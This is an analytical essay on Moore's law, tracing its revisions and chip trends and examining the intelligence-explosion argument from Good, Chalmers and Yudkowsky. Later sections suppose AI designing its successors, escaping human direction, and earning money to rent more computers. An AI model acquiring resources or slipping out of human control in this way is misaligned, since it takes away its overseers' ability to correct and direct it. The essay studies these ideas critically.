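# Moore's law and the claim that technology will come to improve itself

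## What Moore's law says and how its meaning changed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965 with an interval of one year, which he lengthened to two years in 1975. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms a whole electronic circuit at once, instead of wiring separate parts together by hand. Most of the components on a modern chip are transistors, the switches that carry out computations and store data.

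Other writers have made the much stronger claim that computing technology will eventually redesign itself, with each improved version speeding up the next improvement. They often cite Moore's law as evidence. But human engineers produced the doubling that Moore observed, and a count of components doesn't show who or what designed them. How far the doubling supports the stronger claim depends first on what has been doubling, which people have defined in several ways since 1965.

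### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and takes a time T to double, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

The doubling time, T, is constant under exponential growth, so going from 50 components to 100 takes as long as going from 50 million to 100 million. Exponential growth is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A yearly growth rate g converts to a doubling time in years by T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For example, a quantity that grows 41% a year doubles about every two years.

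Small differences in the doubling time T lead to enormous differences in growth. In ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, 32-fold if it doubles every two years, and only about 10-fold if it doubles every three years. Over four decades, as Ilkka Tuomi pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the gap between a one-year and a three-year doubling time reaches eight orders of magnitude, so one chip on the faster path would hold as many transistors as 100 million chips on the slower one.

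### The 1965 paper

The trade magazine *Electronics* had asked Moore for a ten-year forecast of the components industry. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the military bought most integrated circuits at the time, and that an integrated circuit cost considerably more than the same circuit built from individual parts. His main message in the forecast was that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option, and he used the doubling to support that argument.

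That argument turns on a U-shaped curve. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the cost of manufacturing one component against the number of components on the chip. At the left end of the curve, where circuits are simple, packaging dominates the cost. A chip with ten components needs much the same piece of silicon and the same package as a chip with five, so doubling the count nearly halves the cost of each component. At the right end, yield takes over. Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and it falls as chips grow more complex, because one flaw can ruin the whole circuit. In a simplified form, if a chip costs F to make whatever it holds, and a fraction Y(n) of chips with n components work, then each working component costs

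F / (n × Y(n)).

Adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component as long as 1% more components reduces the yield by less than 1%. Beyond that point, the cost per component rises. At any given state of manufacturing, there is therefore a number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest, and Moore put it at about 50 in 1965.

Many potential customers expected low yields to make integrated circuits impractical. Only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked at the time, and critics calculated that if each transistor had a 20% chance of working, a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 390,000. The lithography specialist Chris Mack explained the mistake in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The calculation assumes that transistors fail independently, but defects cover an area of the silicon, like splashes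 of paint, and one defect can ruin two neighbouring transistors as easily as one. A circuit of eight transistors therefore had a yield close to that of eight separate ones.

As manufacturing improved, the whole U-curve moved down and its bottom moved to the right. Tuomi distinguishes two ways Moore used this shift. First, Moore used the cost curves to estimate that the chip with the lowest cost per component had about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. From these he projected about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. Those numbers imply a doubling roughly every 14 to 16 months. Second, he looked at actual devices, treated them as examples of the lowest-cost chip of their year, and found that their component counts had doubled every year. Starting from one component in 1959, yearly doubling gives 2⁶ = 64 in 1965 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975, which is the source of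 his forecast of 65,000.

Moore based his forecast on only five data points, which covered six years and all came from his own company, Fairchild. The earliest was Fairchild's first planar transistor, which was a single device and not an integrated circuit. The latest was a chip of about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. The others were members of Fairchild's Micrologic family. In the paper, Moore called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why it should not hold for at least ten years. He also checked that the forecast was physically possible. With the tolerances of 1965, an engineer could fit a transistor into a square two-thousandths of an inch across. That allows a quarter of a million per square inch, so 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He thought better yields required engineering effort but no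 new science.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, chips had stayed surprisingly close to the line. Moore later counted nine doublings where he had forecast ten, in an interview that accompanied the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead*. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore explained the growth as the product of separate factors.

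| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing, hence higher density | about 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Product | about 64,000 | 16 |

Moore measured chip area and line width directly, and together they account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Annual doubling required an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to the cleverness of designers, who had learned to remove the strips of silicon that isolate components from each other, tighten the wiring, and generally waste less of the surface. Because he calculated this factor from what the other two left unexplained, its size depends on which chip ends the series.

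Tuomi objected to this. The chip was a 16,384-bit memory device, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components but counted as 64,000 in his arithmetic. The objection is fair, but it matters less than Tuomi's tone suggests. With 32,000 components, the remainder falls from 100 to 50 and the total from 16 doublings to 15, which is still about one every 13 months.

Future gains from cleverness were limited because the memory device, a charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components about as closely as the manufacturing process allowed. In a CCD, electric charge passes from one site straight to the next, so the array needs no separate contacts inside it. Moore judged that better packing could yield at most another factor of four. Without the table's 6.6 doublings from cleverness, 9.3 remain over 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore later recalled that he had rounded the share of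 cleverness up to half "for simplicity's sake", which halved the number of doublings and so lengthened the doubling time from one year to two.

Moore predicted the new rate of growth correctly, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. Intel was preparing larger CCD memories, which he thought would sustain the yearly doubling until about 1980. They proved useless as memory because stray alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out several bits at once. Intel dropped them, and growth slowed immediately. In the 1975 speech, Moore also said that wafers, the round slices of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later calculated that the trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. Moore retold the story in 2006, when the industry was using 12-inch wafers, as an example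 of how ridiculous it can be to extrapolate an exponential.

### Several laws under one name

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named the observation "Moore's law" (Computer History Museum, *1965*). The name embarrassed Moore for about 20 years. He told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that it was "not a law in any real respect", only an observation and a projection.

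The meaning of Moore's law had already changed by the time the name caught on. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he counted those on the most complex chip that anyone could make. The two counts can differ greatly. Tuomi cites a 1979 article in which Moore drew the curve as a limit, with most of Intel's chips at the time falling one to three orders of magnitude below it. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips between 1965 and 1968 because none of those made in that period came near the limit. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in Science and in Scientific American in 1977 under a title that no longer specified complex circuits, so readers could easily think it described chips in general.

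Moore disowned the best-known version of his law, a doubling every 18 months. "I never said 18 months", he told Gibbs (1997) in *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview for Scientific American. In another interview, for the trade magazine Engineer Live, he attributed the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was describing computer performance. House reasoned that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and that the transistors also switched faster. A doubling every 24 months is half a doubling a year, and a doubling every 18 months is two-thirds of one. Speed has to supply the difference of one-sixth, so performance per transistor must double every six years, or grow by about 12% a year.

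People then began to apply House's number to the transistor count. Tuomi found this version in an official industry roadmap, in papers by economists, and in April 2002 on Intel's own website, which attributed it to the 1965 paper. Other writers applied the law to the computing power of whole machines, which also depends on memory, disks and software, or to the price of computing power, which also depends on competition and profit margins. Each of these extensions needs a new assumption. Counting transistors cannot show whether computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

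These changes help explain the law's reputation for accuracy. When the old statement stopped fitting the industry, a new one replaced it under the same name, and people credited it with the old one's record. The 1975 forecast looked like a refinement of a proven rule, although it used a different quantity and a different argument. Mack also describes the law as a series of versions. In his "Moore's Law 1.0", manufacturers put more components on each chip. In "Moore's Law 2.0", which dominated from about the 1990s, they made each transistor smaller and cheaper, even if most chips held fewer transistors than they could.

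### Whether chips kept to the law

In 2002, Tuomi argued that Moore's law could not be coming to an end because "It never was valid". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who sees the law as one case of a much broader pattern, disputed this.

Tuomi's main test uses Intel's microprocessors. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Had the count doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more. Growth was also irregular. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, closer to 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. It then dropped sharply because Intel moved more cache memory, a fast store for frequently used data, onto the processor chip, which had little to do with smaller transistors. Intel's processors had carried some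 cache since the 486 series, but an additional cache sat on separate chips. Intel began putting that cache on the processor chip too with the second generation of its Celeron processors. In 1998 this change took one Celeron model from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months.

The dates on these graphs are another weakness. A type of chip stays on sale for about a decade, and whoever draws the graph chooses where in that decade to put the point. Memory chips of 16 kilobits came onto the market in 1976, but they belong in 1983 if dated by the volume shipped, which is probably the better guide to when they were cheapest to make. Being able to move each point by seven years makes it easy to get a straight line. Moore's 1965 statement was explicitly about the time of lowest cost, but few later graphs use that date.

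This evidence refutes the 18-month version as a statement about transistors, along with the idea that the doublings came at regular intervals. It is much weaker against the two-year version. Going from 2,250 transistors to 42 million in 29 years takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24.5 months. By Tuomi's own figures, the Pentium 4 has only about 10 million fewer transistors than a two-year doubling time predicts. Mack likewise gives a doubling time of about two years for logic chips since the early 1970s and about 18 months for memory chips, whose repetitive layout makes them simpler to design. So the doubling time Moore named in 1975 held up well as a long-run average for processors, though the pace varied and some of the growth came from a change in what engineers chose to put on the chip.

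### Why clock speeds stopped rising

House's version depended on transistors that got faster as they got smaller, and for about three decades they did. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the rule behind it in the 1970s. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, and lower its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it must take on per volt in order to switch, also falls by k. It switches k times as fast, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can tick k times as often. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

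capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency,

which changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². The area of the transistor shrinks by 1/k² as well. Power per square millimetre therefore stays the same, and the chip runs faster without running hotter. Moore had given the gist of this in 1965, when he remarked that shrinking a circuit would let it run at higher speed for the same power per unit area.

The rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors fell below about 100 nanometres. At that size, electrons leak through a transistor even when it is supposed to be off. To control the current, engineers had to stop lowering the voltage. With the voltage fixed, the power of each transistor no longer falls as it shrinks, because the expression above becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1. But each transistor still takes up less room, so heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², doubling whenever density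 doubles. Moore told Engineer Live that Intel's chief technology officer had extrapolated the trend to an energy density greater than that of the sun's surface.

Manufacturers responded by keeping clock speeds at a few gigahertz and using the additional transistors for more processor cores, each of which can run a separate program. Two cores double performance only when the work divides neatly into two parts. From the mid-2000s, transistor density kept increasing, but the speed of a single stream of instructions improved much more slowly, so transistor counts were no longer a reliable guide to performance. Mack summarized the change by saying that the law had become more about cost than performance.

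### Density, cost and price-performance in 2025 and 2026

Since then density, the cost of a transistor and the computing power that a dollar buys have drifted apart as well.

Density still increases, but in smaller steps. Moore described a generation of manufacturing technology as one that doubles the number of components in a given area, and he saw the industry introduce one every three years and later every two. The newest generation from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, is called 2 nanometres, though the name is no longer a measurement. The website Live in the Future (2026) estimates that it is 15 to 23% denser than the previous 3-nanometre generation. That is a single estimate from a minor source, but HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* also reports that new generations add less density than they used to. If the estimate is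 about right, doubling the density now takes three to five generations.

A transistor's cost is the cost of finished silicon per unit of area times the transistor's area. For decades chipmakers kept the cost of the silicon steady, at what Moore liked to call a billion dollars an acre, so every gain in density made transistors cheaper. By 2015, according to Mack, the cost per unit of area was rising about 10% a year, but transistor area was shrinking by about 25% a year, which still made each transistor some 17% cheaper than the year before. But Zvi Or-Bach of the firm MonolithicIC 3D had reported in 2014 that the cost per transistor had not fallen since the 28-nanometre generation, and a Google chart in Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* shows it flat from then on.

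Whether transistors get cheaper in the 2-nanometre generation depends on the wafer price, which TSMC's customers negotiate in private. Design & Reuse, a trade site, cites press reports of about $30,000 a wafer, against $20,000 for the previous generation, and concludes that the cost per transistor will rise. The consultancy Simon-Kucher agrees that shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. But PhoneArena cites a Taiwanese report that the older wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000, which makes the increase only 10 to 20%. If density rises by 15 to 23%, and yields are ignored, the larger price increase makes a transistor 22 to 30% more expensive, while the smaller one leaves its cost between 11% lower and 4% higher. Under either estimate, the cost does not fall by the 30% or so per generation that used to be normal. Equipment prices are part of the reason. Simon-Kucher puts one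 current lithography machine at about $220 million and its successor at about $380 million, and counts three companies competing at the leading edge, down from a dozen in 2000.

Computing power per dollar appears to be doing far better, at least for the chips that train and run AI. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. The 90% interval is 36 to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 16 to 27 months. The start and end values alone, 5.6 × 10¹¹ and 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, would suggest about 40% a year. These figures are adjusted for inflation and cover only hardware. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks a similar measure, better software often adds large speed-ups.

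Growth of 49% a year in computing power per dollar is close to the old two-year doubling, but it does not by itself show that Moore's law still holds. Computing power per dollar is transistors per dollar multiplied by computing power per transistor. If a dollar buys roughly as many transistors as it did some years ago, most of the gain has to come from how designers use them, with perhaps some from changes in what sellers charge. In 1975 Moore called this kind of contribution from designers "cleverness", and he expected the part of it that he was measuring to run out.

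### Moore on machines that improve themselves

The 1965 paper contains one sentence on automated design. After showing that chips of 65,000 components were possible, Moore asked when building them would justify the cost of engineering them. A manufacturer could spread that cost over many identical chips. Or perhaps, he wrote, "newly devised design automation procedures" could turn a logic diagram into a finished device. An engineer would still decide what the circuit should do and draw the diagram, and a computer would take over the drafting. Moore was concerned with cost, and did not suggest that the resulting chips would run better design programs or that each round of design would go faster than the last. According to Tuomi, by 1979 Moore reckoned that the cost of designing a chip was doubling every two years and overtaking the cost of making it. The industry had coped so far by moving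 to products such as memory chips, which take little design work and sell in large numbers.

He had doubts about artificial intelligence. When Engineer Live asked him whether computers would ever approach the processing power of the human brain, he answered that they were "going in the wrong direction". He said they had been built to solve problems in a particular way, and that achieving human intelligence would require studying how the brain works and starting afresh. But he thought steady work on a single ability, such as understanding language, could succeed and would dramatically change how people use computers.

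Moore's one direct statement on self-improving machines dates from June 2008, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, the idea that machines of greater than human intelligence will build still more intelligent successors in ever quicker cycles. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) includes Moore among a dozen or so technologists and scientists giving their opinions. "I am a skeptic", he said. He thought the singularity unlikely "at least for a long time", and admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. He then said that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands that can manipulate things, and that he could not see machines reaching that level of complexity.

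Moore's argument was about bodies, though a student essay, Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), wrongly reports it as an argument from the complexity of the brain. He did not appeal to the limits of his own law, although he had told interviewers for years that no exponential lasts, and he did not object to the idea of a loop in which machines design better machines. He allowed that machines might one day become "intellectually more capable than humans". Designing chips and writing programs is mostly intellectual work, so he left open the possibility that the claim of self-improvement starts from.

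## Where the self-improvement claim comes from and what separates it from Moore's law

The idea that machines will design better machines is older than Moore's law. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put it in writing in 1959. He finished the first draft of his best-known paper on it in April 1963, two years before Moore's article. Other people later combined the two ideas, which requires several assumptions that counting components can't establish.

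### Von Neumann, Good and Minsky

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's work of 1948 and 1949 on automata, machines that run by themselves according to fixed rules. Von Neumann wrote that automata below a "critical size" can build only simpler automata. One might expect this of any machine, since it has to contain both a plan of the product and the means of making it. But above the critical size, he wrote, construction "can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others that are more complex and more capable than itself. The threshold is a level of complexity, not a rate of improvement. In 1951, Turing made a related prediction that learning machines would outstrip people before long and eventually take control, but he had learning in mind more than the design of new machines.

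Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that design would drive the improvement of machines. Once people have a good enough machine, he wrote, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" follows in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how this might come about. He suggested starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and one that matched the baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe progress far faster than any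 science had ever seen. He thought that better computers and, especially, better programming techniques were speeding up work on AI. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but uninspired at everything else. He thought a ceiling was unlikely. In a note, he mentioned that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, just as some businesses and countries are too large to run well. At the end of the chapter, an editor questioned whether a lack of intelligence is what limits scientific progress, since some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

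In a 1966 article excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that a self-improving program must have at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and be able to recognize an improvement when it finds one. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both abilities. The programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which put them below a threshold like von Neumann's. Once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

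### Good's argument of 1965

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is only a few sentences long, and it breaks down like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
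3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

If "better" means better than people could design, the third line follows from the first two, but only because Good included the ability to design machines in his definition. An explosion also requires the machine to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gave an argument for this step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People designed the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a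 machine better than any they could design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine.

This still doesn't guarantee an explosion, because intelligence could rise with every generation without ever rising far. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 22% more intelligent than the first. If each generation managed 10%, the 25th successor would be almost 11 times as intelligent as the first machine. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that the gains wouldn't shrink in this way, and most of the later debate is about that assumption.

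Good said at the outset that there would be "no reference to transistors, diodes, and cryogenics", but he did make one forecast about hardware. He expected great advances in miniaturization by 1980, and large computers running at a billion pulses per second. He used this to work out what kind of machine to build. Computers would be perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but the brain has billions of neurons working at once, so an ultraintelligent machine would probably also need to do many things in parallel. The four lines above include none of this, and Good gave no rate of growth from which to calculate a date. He only gave his opinion that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

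Cheaper hardware matters at an earlier stage of the argument, because it helps determine whether anyone can afford the first machine. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a person would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million, which he called a "millikeynes" after an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world. Ten halvings of the price per neuron would have cut the cost to about $98 million, well within that limit. If the price had halved as often as the number of components on a chip doubled under Moore's law, this would have taken 10 to 20 years. Cheaper neurons would not have settled how to connect them or what the finished machine could design.

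Good also made an argument about cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this, and it is a much bigger assumption than his tone suggests.

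### What it can mean for technology to modify itself

People who say that technology will come to modify itself may mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that engineers use computers to help design computers, as Moore suggested in 1965. Nobody disputes that this happened, but people still decide what to build.

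A program can also alter its own code, but improving itself once does not start a continuing process of improvement. For example, an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into efficient machine instructions, can be run on itself. This makes it faster, but a second run brings no further gain because the first has already removed the inefficiencies the compiler can detect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to a man earning $100,000 a year who buys a single bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. His income rises to $100,500 a year, but his total earnings still grow in a straight line. They grow exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting what the bonds pay.

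Some researchers have tried to prove that self-improvement is impossible or negligible, but their proofs usually concern isolated programs. Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses one such proof in the later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). That proof defines self-improvement as an increase in a program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the same result. In an isolated deterministic system, this can grow only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but rejects the definition, because an AI could invent powerful technology without increasing its Kolmogorov complexity. He also points out that an AI need not be isolated.

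Good had in mind an AI that designs its successor, which then designs a successor of its own. The successor might be a revised version of the same program, an entirely different one, or a program running on better chips. Yudkowsky would also count an AI that earns money and rents more computers, since the system as a whole then has more capacity to solve problems. This version of the self-improvement claim matters most for Moore's law, because people often cite the doubling as evidence for it.

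The broadest claim, that technology as a whole will escape human direction, goes back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Another version comes from von Neumann. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled talking with him about technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, whereas Vinge used the term to mean the creation of minds greater than human ones.

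Technology could escape human direction without any AI designing its successor, if ordinary innovation moved too fast for institutions to follow. AI could also design its successors and remain under human control. Good hoped for a machine that would do this and explain how to control them. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, starts from AI that speeds up research and considers a century of technological progress within a few years. That would put enormous pressure on human decision-making, but the rate of progress alone does not determine whether people would lose control.

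### From more components to AI that designs its successor

To get from Moore's observation to AI that designs its successor, all of the following have to hold:

1. More components on a chip mean more computing per dollar.
2. More computing per dollar leads to machine intelligence.
3. That intelligence can do the research needed to design better chips or better AI.
4. Research is what limits progress, and not factories, experiments or money.
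5. Each improvement makes the next one no harder than the added research capacity can cover.

When transistors became cheaper and faster as they shrank, doubling the number of components on a chip also increased computing per dollar, but it no longer does so reliably.

The link from computing to intelligence is harder to judge. An entry on Moore's law at LessWrong, an AI discussion forum, describes the law as a common reason to expect artificial general intelligence and as crucial for emulating a whole brain in software. But in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky explained why raw computing power can be close to useless. He estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices. A computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to search them all. At one doubling every two years, computing power takes about 800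 years to grow by a factor of 10¹²⁰. Programs play chess well because programmers found ways to avoid nearly all of that search.

Both hardware and software contributed to the later progress of computer chess. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power lets an unchanged program look ahead only linearly further. The program's rating also rises roughly linearly, so steadily doubling the hardware steadily improves its play. In the years just before 2013, however, chess algorithms improved much faster than the hardware. Since then, the abilities of large neural networks have grown with the computing power used to train them, which makes the case for hardware considerably stronger than it looked to Minsky. But these networks also needed training methods and data, which more transistors do not provide. Cheap computing is best seen as one input to machine intelligence, and Moore's law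 is evidence only about that input.

Good made the ability to do design research part of his definition of such an intelligence. Whether an actual machine has that ability must be tested, and can't be inferred from its component count. A machine could be excellent at many intellectual tasks and still lack what Minsky asked for, which was an understanding of its own workings and the ability to tell a real improvement from an apparent one.

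Moore's law also doesn't show whether research is what limits progress. In 2008, when people were citing an 18-month doubling time, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment about this. Suppose Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or suppose they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not copy the technology. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would be about 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, so computing was unlikely to be the bottleneck.

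A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and that engineers had needed better simulations to make transistors smaller. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Neither claimed to work at Intel, and the one-month figure is a guess. But the experiment is useful because it focuses on how much computer speed limits engineers' progress. If it limits them little, faster computers will do little to bring forward the next generation of chips. An AI that replaced the engineers would instead ease a shortage of engineering labor, and progress would then be limited by whatever was scarce next, such as factory time.

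The curve does not meet the requirement about rising difficulty, though it can seem to. Engineers kept doubling the component count for decades, which can look as if each gain made up for the added difficulty of the next. But the count does not measure how much research went into each doubling, and if that amount rose steeply, the same smooth curve would be a sign of trouble. Steady exponential growth is not an explosion anyway. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrates this on its blog with a savings account. At 1% interest the balance grows exponentially, but the owner never gets rich in a burst. The blog puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year, a doubling about every 18 months. That is much faster, but the doubling time is still constant.

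### Keeping the claim without the curve

Several of the claim's more careful defenders accept much of this, and have tried to do without Moore's law altogether. Chalmers's 2010 argument is the clearest attempt. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

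1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long from three premises he calls equivalence, extension and amplification. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to create such systems. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

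Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. For the amplification premise, he relies on Good's reasoning. He assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be compared, and he acknowledges that people might dispute this.

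None of the premises is about transistors. Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive, because he thought that the history of AI pointed to software as the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms. He also set very loose time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. It makes little difference over centuries whether computing power doubles every two years or every five.

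Hardware still matters to Chalmers's argument. An emulated brain has to run on something, and his case that people will be able to emulate one depends on continued progress in technology. He also extrapolates, though vaguely, when he discusses the move from AI to AI+, writing that "given the way that computer technology always advances", it is natural to expect AI+ to be just around the corner. The argument that superintelligence will arrive at some point doesn't need a trend, but the claim that it will arrive soon partly depends on one.

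Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon went further in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommends as a compact overview. They looked for outcomes that many different paths could lead to, without assuming that Moore's law would continue, that hardware trends determine progress in software, or even that progress in AI would speed up. Their argument would therefore still hold if chips stopped improving, since people could copy and edit an AI on existing hardware. But it is less precise about how quickly any of the paths would lead to those outcomes.

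### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once relied on Moore's law. In a 1996 article, by Chalmers's account, he extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, and he combined Moore's law with the speed explosion, the argument that designers who run on computers will produce faster computers at ever shorter intervals. He later marked the article obsolete. By 2008 he was calling Moore's law "a red herring". He did not think anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on its continuing.

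His main reason was that better minds are not the same as bigger or faster ones. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one. If intelligence depends on how a mind is organized, then more computing alone may not produce a better mind. Quantity could still matter, since human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

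The 2013 report replaces the curve with what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its abilities to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, each of which adds to its abilities. The outcome depends on how much ability it gains in return. Chalmers had made a similar point in a 2012 reply to critics. He identified the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The constant 10% gains in the earlier example meet this condition, and the shrinking gains do not.

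Yudkowsky illustrates the self-improvement claim with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products, and without those delayed neutrons k would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could run the experiment safely because he understood the process. He could not have learned from a graph of past neutron counts how small an increase in k would cut the doubling time from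 two minutes to a fraction of a second.

The same caution applies to extrapolating Moore's law. If AI replaced the human researchers behind the curve, its past shape would be a poor guide to its future one, whether growth then sped up or stalled. Yudkowsky describes three broad possibilities:

| Return on reinvestment | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes exponentially more work | AI improves a little and levels off |
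| k slightly above 1 | AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps to a doubling of the economy every few months |
| k far above 1, with quick returns | AI can improve its own algorithms and hardware, as people never could with their brains | Capabilities rise very fast |

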